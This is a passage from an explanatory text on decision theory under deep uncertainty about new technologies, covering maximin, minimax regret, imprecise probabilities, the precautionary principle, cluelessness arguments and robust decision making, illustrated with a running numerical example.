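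Without the third state, the two rules would not conflict. The largest regrets would be 200 for adopting, 20 for waiting and 100 for never adopting, so minimax regret would pick waiting. Maximin would rank waiting and never adopting equally, since the worst payoff of each would be 0, and both above adopting. The third state lowers the worst payoff of waiting to −150, but maximin still favours waiting because the worst payoff of adopting is −200. It also raises the largest regret of waiting from 20 to 250, because adopting would have produced a gain in that state instead of a loss.

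The conflict therefore depends on how much good early adoption would do in the world where delay is dangerous. If early adoption were worth only 50 there, waiting and adopting would have the same largest regret, and below 50 minimax regret would pick waiting. This figure doesn't affect maximin's choice, because it is not the worst outcome of either option. But maximin has no built-in preference for delay, and it too would pick adopting now if waiting could lead to a loss of more than 200.

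Analysts who simulate plans across many futures often compare them by regret, but some have used maximin. Heal and Millner describe a climate study by Richard Woodward and Richard Bishop, who ran a standard economic model with one catastrophic scenario and one moderate one, and let policy-makers revise their choice in 2085. Under maximin, the best plan was to prepare for the catastrophe and change course later if the moderate scenario proved correct. That plan depends on the assumption that preparing for the wrong scenario is not itself a disaster, which the third state in the table removes.

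### Milnor's theorem

In *Games Against Nature*, the mathematician John Milnor (1951) studied these rules by their axioms and proved that none meets all the requirements people would naturally make of such a rule. The table shows where each one fails.

Milnor also considered the old principle of insufficient reason, under which a chooser with no reason to think any state more likely than another gives them all equal probabilities. The average payoff is then 0 for adopting, about −23 for waiting and −100 for never adopting, so the chooser adopts. But suppose an analyst divides "harmful" into "harmful through accidents" and "harmful through misuse", with the same payoffs in both. With four states, the averages become −50 for adopting and −17.5 for waiting, so the chooser now waits, although nobody has learned anything. This breaks the requirement that duplicating a state should change nothing.

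Maximin satisfies that requirement but fails another that seems reasonable: a payment made regardless of the choice should not change the choice. Suppose an insurer will pay the chooser 60 if the technology is harmful, whether or not the chooser has adopted it. This raises the worst payoff of adopting from −200 to −140 but leaves the worst payoff of waiting at −150, so maximin switches from waiting to adopting. Hurwicz's rule can fail in the same way.

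The insurance payment does not change the choice under minimax regret, because the best payoff in that state rises by the same amount. However, adding an option can change the choice even if the new option is not chosen. Suppose the new option is to back a rival technology that is worth 0 if the first is safe, 60 if it is harmful and −300 if delay is disastrous. The chooser would reject this option, whose largest regret is 400. But adding it raises the largest regret of adopting to 260, while that of waiting stays at 250, so the rule now favours waiting. A lobby could therefore reverse a regulator's decision by proposing an option it knows the regulator will reject.

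In *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, Gustafsson (2022) later showed that the trouble with duplicate states also arises without equal probabilities. If two options have payoffs (2, 1) and (1, 2) in two states whose likelihoods nobody can compare, they are equally good by symmetry. Splitting the second state turns them into (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2), which should still be equally good if splitting changes nothing. A third option, (2, 2, 1), has the same payoffs as (1, 2, 2) in a different order, so by symmetry those two are equally good. It follows that (2, 2, 1) is only as good as (2, 1, 1), which is absurd because (2, 2, 1) has a higher payoff in the second state and the same payoffs in the others.

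Anyone who insists that splitting states should not affect the choice must therefore give up another principle that seems compelling. Maximin violates the principle that an option is better than another if it is never worse and sometimes better. In the version of the example without the third state, it ranked waiting and never adopting equally, although waiting is worth 80 more if the technology is safe. Gustafsson considers counting two states as distinct only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them, but concedes that this would probably increase the number of states enormously.

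Because of these failures, nobody can settle a dispute about a technology just by announcing a rule, though the rules are still useful. All the rules also need a complete table. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, points out that decision theorists have mostly required choosers to know less about probabilities and values, while still assuming that they have listed every act worth considering and every contingency that matters. In the running example, maximin and minimax regret disagree about adopting now only because of the third column. A chooser who overlooked it would reject immediate adoption under either rule.

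### Sets of probabilities

A regulator often knows something about likelihoods, even if not enough for a single figure, and the rules so far throw that knowledge away. Imprecise probabilities, which represent beliefs by a set of probability distributions, retain it. The best-known rule for using such a set is maxmin expected utility. For each option, the chooser finds the distribution in the set that gives it the lowest expected utility, and then picks the option for which this lowest figure is highest:

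choose the option a that maximises min over P in C of E_P[u(a)],

where C is the set of distributions and u measures how good each outcome is.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave this rule a foundation like Savage's by proving that a person follows it exactly when their preferences satisfy five axioms, two of which are unusual. The first weakens Savage's sure-thing principle. Someone who prefers one act to another must still prefer it when both are mixed with the same certain outcome, but not necessarily when both are mixed with the same uncertain one. The second, uncertainty aversion, requires a mixture of two equally good acts to be at least as good as either, because mixing can hedge.

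Weisbach illustrates the rule with a coin whose chance of heads lies somewhere between 40 and 60 per cent. One ticket costs 50 dollars and pays 110 on heads, and another costs the same and pays 110 on tails. Whatever the chance of heads, at least one ticket has a positive expected value. But each has an expected loss of 6 dollars in its worst case, so someone who follows the rule refuses both when they are offered separately. That person would buy them together, because the pair costs 100 dollars and is certain to pay 110. An official who judges each proposal separately by its worst case could therefore reject a set of proposals that is certain to do good.

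In the table, suppose that the chance of harm lies between 20 and 40 per cent and the chance that delay is disastrous is at most 10 per cent. Adopting has a worst expected value of −20, when the chance of harm is 40 per cent. Waiting has a worst expected value of +25, so the chooser should wait. If the chance that delay is disastrous could be as high as 30 per cent, waiting has a worst expected value of −21 and adopting is slightly better. The decision therefore depends on the limits of these ranges, and people who disagree about the technology will probably disagree about the limits too. In some economic models of AI adoption, regulators can nonetheless use worst-case guarantees of this type.

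Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a less extreme rule in 2005, the smooth ambiguity model. The chooser gives each distribution a subjective weight μᵢ and maximises

Σ μᵢ φ(E_i[u(a)]),

where E_i is the expectation under distribution i and φ is a curve. If φ is straight, this is ordinary expected utility with averaged probabilities. If φ bends downwards, the chooser dislikes options whose expected value varies a lot from one distribution to another.

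If two equally credible models put the chance of harm in the original two-state example at 0.2 and 0.4, adopting is worth 40 under the first and −20 under the second, or 10 on average. With φ(x) = −exp(−x/50), the chooser values adopting as much as a sure gain of 1.5, and still prefers it to never adopting. With a more sharply bent curve, φ(x) = −exp(−x/20), adopting is equivalent to a sure loss of 7.1, and the chooser declines. As the curve bends further, the equivalent sure amount approaches −20, the value of adopting under maxmin expected utility.

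Aversion to ambiguity can strengthen or weaken the case for precautions. Heal and Millner report that in their work with Simon Dietz on climate policy, it could raise or lower the best amount of emissions cuts. The result depended on whether the models in which cuts bring high overall welfare are also those in which an extra cut does the most good. In their simulations over time, the aversion increased the benefits of cutting emissions, in some cases dramatically. For a new technology, the corresponding question is whether the models' predictions differ more about the effects of adopting or about the effects of waiting, since an ambiguity-averse chooser will tend to avoid the less certain option.

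### When evidence widens the range of belief

Good's theorem, that free information cannot hurt a lone chooser, relied on a single set of probabilities. With imprecise probabilities, the chooser may become less certain no matter what they learn, which statisticians call dilation.

Suppose someone will toss a coin twice. Heads and tails are equally likely on each toss, but nobody knows how the tosses are connected. The second might always match the first, never match it, or match it some of the time. Before the first toss, the chance of heads on the second is exactly one half. After the first toss, whether it lands heads or tails, that chance could be anything from 0 to 1.

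A ticket costs 40 dollars and pays 100 if the second toss is heads. Before the first toss, the ticket has an expected net gain of 10 dollars under every distribution in the set, so a chooser who uses maxmin expected utility wants to buy it. After seeing the first toss, the same chooser finds a worst case in which heads is impossible, and refuses. The chooser will therefore abandon a plan to watch the first toss and then buy the ticket, even though the plan looked good beforehand and both possible results were foreseeable. Someone who foresees this would pay up to 10 dollars not to see the first toss.

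Something similar could happen with a technology. Suppose a regulator is confident about the overall chance of harm but has no idea whether a small early trial would be a good guide to widespread use or a misleading one. Either result of the trial could leave the regulator with a much wider range of estimates for the chance of harm than before. After pausing to run the trial, the regulator might then be less willing to act and might make a worse decision by its present standards.

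Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, show that Good's theorem fails for the plausible existing theories of choice with imprecise beliefs. They stress that much depends on how people make a series of decisions. Someone who predicts their own later choices and treats them as fixed may want to avoid evidence. Someone who can choose the best plan at the start and carry it out need not avoid it, because one available plan is to ignore the evidence. However, following the plan may later require them to act against the judgment they would make at that point. Bradley and Steele prefer theories that permit people to avoid free evidence over theories that require them to.

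Public bodies have a partial remedy that individuals often lack. A regulator can announce before a trial which findings would lead to approval and which to refusal, and can be legally bound to follow those rules. This preserves the value of waiting only if the regulator knows in advance how to interpret the findings, and deep uncertainty often means not knowing this.

### The precautionary principle as a decision rule

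The most influential wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the United Nations Earth Summit in 1992. Under this principle, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental harm. The principle does not specify how much evidence of a threat a government needs or how much it should spend. Applied beyond the environment, it can also support adopting a technology quickly. If a technology would protect people against an epidemic, a lack of proof that delay will be disastrous is no reason to postpone adopting it.

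Stronger versions of the precautionary principle do give instructions. A group of scientists and activists issued the Wingspread Statement in 1998. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens harm, even without full proof of cause and effect. Sunstein objects that such rules forbid every option, and this is true of the table. Each of the three options could lead to a loss of at least 150, so a rule against risking serious harm excludes all of them. Without the third state, it would have excluded only adoption. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance because people notice some risks and overlook others, such as the harm from going without something new.

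One reply is to restrict the precautionary principle to cases where maximin makes sense. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner did this in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), using conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice. The chooser must have no reliable probabilities, must care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and must face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic, so that nobody can invoke the principle with a far-fetched story.

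These restrictions answer an objection by the economist John Harsanyi. In a 1975 critique of Rawls, Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker who can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago, but must fly to Chicago to start the next day. Because the plane might crash, under maximin the New Yorker must take the dull job, however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi thought it absurd to let a very unlikely event govern the decision. Maximin would not apply under Gardiner's conditions, because airlines have good records of crashes and the traveller cares a great deal about the better job. Rawls had replied that he never meant maximin for small everyday choices.

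The conditions keep maximin from giving absurd recommendations, but they also rule out its use for many technologies. If the benefits include saving lives, the people who would receive them care about gains above the minimum, so the conditions are not met. In the table the guaranteed minimum is a loss of 150, and almost anyone would care about doing better than that. Harsanyi's followers can add that where the conditions do hold, expected utility already recommends great caution, since it counts the gains as nearly worthless and the losses as enormous. Gardiner's version is more useful where the probabilities are truly missing, but someone still has to decide which outcomes are realistic.

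Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, kept the principle broader and made it proportional. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) he requires consistency, which means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. A campaigner who wants to ban a technology because of a mere possibility of catastrophe must therefore accept mere possibilities as grounds against the ban. If the ban could also lead to catastrophe, the campaigner has to raise the standard of evidence until only one of the two possibilities counts, or look for a different precaution. Among the precautions that pass this test, Steel prefers those with lower costs and fewer harmful side effects, a requirement he calls efficiency.

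This answers Sunstein's objection, because a consistent version of the principle can no longer forbid everything. The principle may also support moving quickly. The deaths from an existing disease are well documented, while the long-run dangers of an unfamiliar cure may be speculative, so a high standard of evidence would count the deaths and exclude the dangers. Steel's requirements reveal when the two are judged by different standards, but what the principle recommends still depends on which standard is chosen.

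### Ruin

In 2014 Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Rupert Read, Raphael Douady and colleagues offered a more mathematical defence of precaution, in "The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)". They define ruin as a loss from which there is no recovery, such as the extinction of humanity. If each exposure to a hazard has a probability p of ruin, the chance of surviving n independent exposures is

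(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each exposure carries a 1 per cent chance of ruin, the chance of surviving 100 exposures is about 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving 500 is less than 1 per cent. Someone who keeps repeating the exposure will almost certainly be ruined, however large the average gain each time. Taleb and colleagues conclude that cost-benefit analysis is the wrong tool for such hazards, and that those who want to introduce them should have to prove them safe.

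They try to avoid forbidding everything by limiting the rule to harm that can spread through a whole system. They apply it to genetically modified crops, which can reproduce and cross borders, but not to modest-scale nuclear power, whose accidents they regard as mostly local. Under their version, Harsanyi's traveller may fly to Chicago because a plane crash does not threaten humanity.

The formula is correct, but the conclusion depends on the danger recurring without shrinking. If the chance of ruin is 1 per cent the first time and halves with every repetition, as it might when people learn to use a technology safely, the chance of surviving for ever is about 98 per cent. If a single launch carries a 1 per cent risk and the technology is safe thereafter, the chance of survival is 99 per cent. Such a risk may still be far too high, even though ruin is not inevitable.

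Waiting can also mean repeated exposure to a risk of ruin. If civilisation faces a 0.1 per cent risk of ruin each year, its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 37 per cent. By the same arithmetic that Taleb and colleagues use against taking such risks, a technology that permanently removed this one would be worth some risk of ruin at its launch. Their argument is therefore strongest against risks that people would keep taking indefinitely and that do nothing to reduce other risks. It also does not settle which technologies pose systemic risks. Taleb and colleagues judge that genetically modified crops do and nuclear reactors do not, so their conclusions depend heavily on that judgment.

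### Weitzman's fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similarly drastic conclusion while still using expected utility. His "On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change" (2009) concerns probability distributions with fat tails, in which the chance of an extreme outcome falls slowly as the outcome gets worse. He argued that people who learn about a danger from limited data should expect such tails, because they are unsure how variable the outcomes are. For example, Heal and Millner show that estimates of how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the climate differ most at the highest values, which the data hardly constrain.

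Let future consumption be e^y times today's level, where y is unknown. In a standard model, the value of one more unit of future consumption is e^(−γy), where γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion from the savings problem. If y follows a normal distribution with known mean m and standard deviation σ, the expected value of that extra unit is

exp(−γm + γ²σ²/2),

which is finite. If people have to estimate σ from a small number of observations, y follows Student's t-distribution instead. The probability of a very low y then falls only as a power of its size, while e^(−γy) rises exponentially. Their product grows without limit, and the expected value is infinite. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. Read literally, society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount today for one additional certain unit in the future.

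Weitzman avoided the infinite result by setting a minimum below which consumption could not fall, but he found that the answer then depends heavily on that minimum, about which economists know almost nothing. He concluded that the result of a cost-benefit analysis of a possible catastrophe may depend more on the analyst's assumptions about extreme outcomes than on anything else in the model.

William Nordhaus, whose climate model Weitzman was criticising, replied that the theorem requires special conditions. The tails must be fat enough, and the value of extra consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that society would pay almost anything to remove a tiny chance of extinction, and Nordhaus argued that people do not behave that way towards asteroids and other remote dangers. Their behaviour is weak evidence, since they may simply neglect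 such dangers, but Nordhaus is right that the theorem depends on these conditions.

John Horowitz and Andreas Lange developed another objection, that the infinity applies only to the first small amount saved. If γ is 2 and society has already saved enough to guarantee 1 per cent of today's consumption, the expected value of one further unit cannot exceed 10,000, which is huge but finite. This assumes that the savings would survive the catastrophe, which is plausible for stored grain in a famine but false for extinction.

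Pindyck added that a thin-tailed distribution can also justify large sacrifices if the losses are severe enough. He also pointed out that society faces several possible catastrophes and cannot spend most of its income on each. This matters especially for technologies that might cause one catastrophe and prevent another. If the losses from adopting and from waiting both have fat tails, both expected losses are infinite in Weitzman's model, and comparing them cannot show which option is better.

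## Philosophical arguments about effects nobody can foresee

A table of payoffs includes only the effects that somebody has thought of. Many effects of a new technology appear decades or centuries later, through chains of events that nobody can trace in advance. Some philosophers think this leaves people "clueless", with no reasonable basis for saying which of two acts has better consequences overall. If this is true of new technologies, their long-run effects give no reason either to hurry or to wait.

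### Lenman's argument

Lenman's *Consequentialism and cluelessness* (2000) aimed the argument at consequentialism, the view that an act's rightness depends only on how good its consequences are. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out the steps. Acts that affect which people will exist usually have enormous effects that nobody can trace, because each new person acts and may have descendants. Many of the most important acts plainly affect who will exist, and a great many trivial ones help bring such acts about. The foreseeable consequences are therefore "a drop in the ocean", and we can learn almost nothing from them about which act is best overall.

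*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) illustrates the point with a story told by a priest, Max Tremmel. Johann Kühberger, Tremmel's predecessor as director of music at Passau cathedral, told him that he had once rescued the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, rejects a reply to Lenman that says effects fade with time, like ripples on a pond. Someone who stops to help an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, and that is enough to change which child a couple conceives. Everything that child does is then an effect of stopping, and the number of people affected this way grows with each generation.

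The good and bad effects that nobody foresees may not cancel out. Suppose an act has a foreseeable benefit of 10 and 10,000 independent unforeseen effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1. The unforeseen effects form a random walk, so they will typically add up to about 80 in one direction or the other. The act then has only about a 54 per cent chance of turning out better than doing nothing.

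Greaves accepts this conclusion about how acts actually turn out, but not about their expected value. Each unforeseen effect in the example averages zero, so the act still has an expected value of 10. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. Someone who gives the two stories equal probability can ignore both when deciding whether to help.

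Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, another name for the principle of insufficient reason, which assigns different probabilities when one possible state is split into two. Greaves replies that only the unrestricted principle is flawed. Doctors who interpret medical trials also have to start from some neutral assumption, and few people distrust the results because of it. She admits that nobody has yet stated exactly where the principle holds, so her reply depends on recognising those cases by intuition. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes that they can be separated from the harder ones.

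### When the reasons do not mirror each other

Greaves thinks people face a more serious problem in what she calls complex cases. In these cases, people have some reasons to think one act's unforeseeable consequences will tend to be much better than another's, some reasons to think they will tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators mostly count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But the survivors may have children of their own, and parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. If the population grows as a result, it could strain natural resources or produce more inventors. Foreign funding could also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. The arguments that the world has too many people and the arguments that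 it has too few are not symmetrical, so the lack of a settled answer does not justify giving them equal weight.

A new technology presents both kinds of case. In 1908, cars were certain to change who met whom, and so who was born, but this was no reason to favour or oppose them. Cars also had systematic effects, such as making it easier to live far from work, and people could have argued about whether those would be good or bad in the long run. A regulator can ignore the changes in who is born, but has to consider the systematic effects.

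Greaves is unsure how much complex cases should trouble anyone. People face such cases when they choose a degree course or consider giving up caffeine, and governments face them when they consider raising taxes. Most people regard being paralysed by these decisions as a personal failing. But their ability to decide comfortably isn't evidence that their decisions improve the distant future.

### Hansson's checks

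The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed some practical checks for deciding when unforeseen effects deserve attention. The first check in "Great Uncertainty About Small Things" (2004), his article on nanotechnology, is whether acting and not acting are equally uncertain. A second bridge between Sweden and Denmark might lead to nuclear war through some unimaginable chain of events, but so might a decision not to build it. Introducing a new species of earthworm, however, involves much more uncertainty than leaving the soil alone. Hansson regards this kind of asymmetry as necessary for taking unknown effects seriously, but not sufficient.

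Hansson also asks whether the proposal is new. Some physicists worried that powerful particle accelerators might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Their colleagues dismissed the fear because particles from space already strike the Earth with energies at least as high. Unknown effects also matter less if people know that they will stay within a limited area or period. A chemically stable pesticide is worrying because it spreads and persists. Hansson also advises caution about interfering with complex systems in balance, such as ecosystems.

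These checks are useful because people can often apply them before they know how a technology might do harm. For example, chemists can measure how long a substance lasts without knowing what it will damage. The checks do not necessarily count against the technology. If a new virus is spreading worldwide, the unforeseen effects of going without a vaccine may also be asymmetric, novel and widespread. A regulator who applies the checks to both options will then find that neither set of unknown effects can be ignored, but will still not know which is worse.

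### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen argues that effects of this kind prevent us from ranking even ordinary good acts. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, with Make-A-Wish, an American charity that arranges treats for seriously ill children. At the time, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the malaria charity saved a young child's life for about 4,500 dollars. Make-A-Wish spent about 7,500 dollars on an average wish. The comparison looks easy, but Mogensen argues as follows:

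1. Nearly all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their possible effects on the distant future.
2. The evidence about those effects is so ambiguous that a rational person's beliefs should be imprecise, and should include at least one probability distribution under which Make-A-Wish does more good.
3. A person with imprecise beliefs should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set.
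4. Therefore, someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the malaria charity.

The rule in the third step is called maximality. In the original two-state version of the running example, suppose the chance of harm lies between 20 and 40 per cent. Waiting one period for a perfect verdict is then better than adopting now under every distribution, by 24 to 68, so under maximality the chooser should wait. Suppose the choice also has unforeseen effects on later centuries, which could make waiting better or worse by up to 100 in expectation. The advantage of waiting then ranges from −76 to +168, and the rule permits either choice. Adding 10 to the value of waiting would not change this, because the range would still include negative numbers.

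This result depends on the width of the range. If the unforeseen effects could shift the comparison by only 20, the chooser would still have to wait. Mogensen admits he can't prove that rational beliefs must be spread widely enough for his argument, because philosophers have no agreed account of how imprecise beliefs should follow from evidence. He relies on the intuition that rational beliefs should be spread that widely, and thinks most people share it.

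The first step assumes that distant effects matter no less than near ones. Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. By that estimate, a donation that saves one life would do net harm if it raised the risk of extinction by more than one part in ten thousand trillion, a change too small for any charity evaluator to measure.

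Maximality is also open to objection because, as with Weisbach's coin tickets, it permits someone to refuse two bets in turn that would together guarantee a profit. A stricter rule permits an option only if it is the best one under at least one distribution. This might rule out Make-A-Wish once there are more charities to choose from. For instance, if bednets do harm by increasing the population, a family planning charity might do better than either. The same reasoning could count against a general delay to a technology if, for each way the technology might go wrong, a targeted safeguard would work better than delay. Mogensen doubts that suitable alternatives always exist, since their side effects are uncertain too.

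He is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, and does not think his argument shows they are wrong. But he says he cannot find a decision theory that supports them while giving the distant future full weight and accounting for how little we know.

### Outcomes nobody has conceived

Mogensen's chooser can describe the possible outcomes but is unsure of their probabilities. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni extends the argument to unawareness, where the chooser has not thought of some outcomes at all and can picture others only vaguely, such as a civilisation that has spread through space. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), he argues that we cannot compare strategies by their total consequences once we allow for such outcomes.

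*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026), a later summary, argues from three premises that we have no impartial justification for preferring any act to any other. First, to prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value. Second, if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no reason to expect that this value would be higher than, lower than or equal to the other act's. Third, our understanding is that coarse for any pair of acts. The argument leaves other reasons intact, such as those for being honest or compassionate.

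DiGiovanni argues that effects nobody has conceived of need not cancel out, as effects do in Greaves's simple cases, because each discovery is also evidence about what remains to be discovered. Researchers who find an unexpected danger in a technology may expect more dangers of the same sort, or think they have already found the worst one. It would be a coincidence if these updates balanced exactly. People also tend to notice some kinds of possibility more readily than others, so the ones they know about may be an unrepresentative sample. DiGiovanni applies the argument to efforts to prevent catastrophes from AI, which he thinks are beneficial under some reasonable estimates and harmful under others.

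Critics have challenged all three premises, and the EA Forum devoted its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) to the debate. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill had already argued that unawareness is no more damaging to expected value than ordinary lack of information. DiGiovanni answers that people who are unaware, unlike those who are merely uncertain, cannot specify the outcomes they are weighing.

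The last premise seems the most vulnerable, because it covers every pair of acts. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* points out that calling a question hard is much weaker than claiming that nobody could form a reasonable judgment about it, however carefully they investigated. *The Train to Arbitraryland* adds that it is unclear when understanding becomes too coarse to support a best guess. DiGiovanni answers that this happens when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. He accepts that people can trust their judgment where they understand the mechanisms well and have often succeeded in similar cases.

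A medicines regulator who has to protect patients over the next twenty years has both the understanding and the record of success mentioned in that concession. The argument has far more force against someone who wants to speed up or delay a technology because of its effects on all future generations.

### Keeping options open

A natural response to effects nobody can foresee is to keep options open and leave the hard decisions to people who will know more. The theorems about option value support this when the same person chooses in both periods, with the same aims. But when a society delays a technology for decades, other people will make the later choice. Delay then helps only if they are better informed, want to use their knowledge well and are still able to choose.

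In the running example, waiting for a perfect verdict was worth 56, waiting without learning was worth 8, and adopting now was worth 10. Suppose there is an even chance that each of these three conditions will hold, independently of the others. Later decision-makers who lack the verdict or disregard it will adopt the technology anyway. If they are no longer able to choose, the technology stays banned and is worth 0. The value of waiting is then

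0.5 × (0.25 × 56 + 0.75 × 8) = 10,

which is exactly the value of adopting now. If each condition has an 80 per cent chance of holding, waiting is worth about 31. So the case for keeping options open can survive a good deal of doubt about later decision-makers, but not unlimited doubt. It would be weaker still if badly motivated successors could use the technology in ways that the present generation would never have allowed.

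*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* defends option value by starting from DiGiovanni's own standard. If the verdict of a better-informed evaluator is what matters, people with good reason to trust their successors can favour leaving the choice to them without first working out what they will decide. This is a good reply to the charge that nobody can justify caution without a complete forecast. But the argument depends mostly on trust in the successors, which requires evidence about institutions that may not yet exist.

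Delay also has unforeseeable effects. It changes which rival technologies attract investment, who gains influence and what people learn to worry about. A donor who saves money for a better opportunity may lead others to save too, and an urgent project may fail for lack of funds. Someone who thinks the distant effects of adoption are impossible to weigh cannot assume that those of waiting are neutral. Keeping options open is therefore a sound policy for people who can predict at least roughly how the delay will go, but it does not resolve complex cluelessness.

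### What the other replies cost

Another reply is to make the best precise estimate one can and act on it. Greaves calls this the sceptical response and allows that it may be correct, while Mogensen calls it naive. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, defends precise estimates on practical grounds. He thinks people who use them make better decisions, and that forecasters' success on hard geopolitical questions gives some reason to trust similar guesses about which acts are better. The estimates may be fragile, meaning that a little more thought could change them a lot, and this can be a reason to do more research before acting.

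The drawback is that the choice may rest on an arbitrary number. In the running example, adopting now and waiting for a perfect verdict are equally good when the chance of harm is about 9 per cent. A regulator who puts the chance at 8 per cent will adopt and one who puts it at 10 per cent will wait, though neither could justify choosing one figure over the other. DiGiovanni adds that successful forecasts of the next few years are only weak evidence of an ability to judge effects over centuries.

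Some people would give speculative effects less weight. If they do so simply because the effects are far away, they have to accept strange comparisons, such as one death today counting for as much as about 145 deaths in 500 years at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year. If they instead discount effects for lack of evidence, they risk ignoring the dangers of new technologies when those dangers would be easiest to prevent. Under Steel's consistency requirement, they would also have to discount speculative benefits, such as the possibility that a technology will one day save civilisation.

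A related proposal, which DiGiovanni calls bracketing, is to set aside the effects we are clueless about and compare acts by the rest. He explored a version of it in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025). In practice this usually means relying on near-term effects, so it would restore the ranking of bednets above wishes. For technologies, however, the verdict would depend on which effects happen to be visible first. Bracketing would favour almost anything with clear early benefits and obscure later harms, as the car had in 1908, and would count against a technology with high initial costs and obscure later benefits.

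In "Heuristics for Clueless Agents" (2020), David Thorstad and Mogensen separate the question of which act is best from how a person should choose. Even if the best act depends on the distant future, it may be rational to use a simple rule that ignores most long-run effects. Such rules take less effort and sometimes give better results than elaborate models, which can fit noise instead of a real pattern. *A case for ignoring unawareness* similarly recommends preferring simple, robust arguments.

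This would let a regulator act without claiming to have solved the problem of the far future. DiGiovanni objects that we still need a reason to think a particular rule leads to better consequences overall, and nobody can check a rule's results over a thousand years. A more modest defence is that a rule has worked well over decades in similar cases. That defence is weakest for a technology that fails Hansson's test of novelty, because there may be few similar cases.

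## Simulations that test strategies across many futures

Planners can build a computer model of what a technology with few precedents might do, vary the uncertain assumptions, and look for a strategy that copes with most of the results. The best-known method, robust decision making, grew out of an argument over combat simulations at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. Marchau and colleagues recount that when a British task force set out for the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the course of the war. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were meant to provide insight rather than predictions. The sceptics wondered how useful that insight could be if nobody could trust the models' predictions.

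Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, proposed running such models hundreds to millions of times with different assumptions, rather than once with the analysts' best estimates. Analysts then look for a robust strategy, meaning one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

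### How robust decision making works

Analysts first list the actions available, the uncertainties outside the decision-makers' control, the measures of success, and the possible relationships that connect these. Each combination of uncertainties and relationships is one future. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Propose a strategy, perhaps one that people are already debating.
2. Run it and its alternatives through the model in every future.
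3. Calculate its regret in each future, which is how far it falls short of the best alternative there.
4. Search the results for the conditions under which it fails.
5. Revise the strategy to deal with those conditions, run it again, and compare what each version costs and achieves.

Minimax regret uses only the largest of these regrets. In robust decision making, analysts more often count the futures in which a strategy's regret stays below a tolerable limit.

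The running example can show how this works. Suppose an analyst knows neither the chance of harm, p, nor the probability s that a one-period test would catch a harmful technology. The analyst considers every value of p from 0 to 30 per cent and every value of s from 0 to 100 per cent, spread evenly, and treats each pair as one future. With the original discounting, waiting for the test is better than adopting now when

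p × (3 + 8s) > 1,

which is true in about 46 per cent of these futures.

In step 4, analysts use algorithms to find a short description of the failures, a technique called scenario discovery. One common algorithm starts with all the futures and repeatedly trims away thin slices that contain few failures, until most of those left are failures. Analysts have to balance the description's simplicity against its accuracy. In the example, "the chance of harm is below 9 per cent" describes only futures in which waiting loses, but it covers just 56 per cent of them. "Below 15 per cent" covers 81 per cent, but waiting wins in about one in eight of the futures it describes.

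Scenario discovery reduces what experts have to estimate. Helgeson describes an illustrative study of the reservoirs that serve Boston. The researchers divided possible climates into those in which the existing reservoirs would have at least a 95 per cent chance of meeting demand in any year, and those too dry for that. Climate scientists then only had to judge how likely the dry group was, not produce a detailed regional forecast. But Helgeson points out that "too dry" covers both a slight shortfall and a severe one. The dividing line also applies only to the existing reservoirs, and may be wrong for judging a new dam.

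### The Colorado River study

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people and more than 4.5 million acres of farmland. In 2010 the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states began a study of whether it could keep supplying them until 2060. Marchau and colleagues report that analysts combined thousands of possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules, which gave 23,508 futures. Some of the flow sequences came from historical records, some from evidence of ancient climates and some from climate models.

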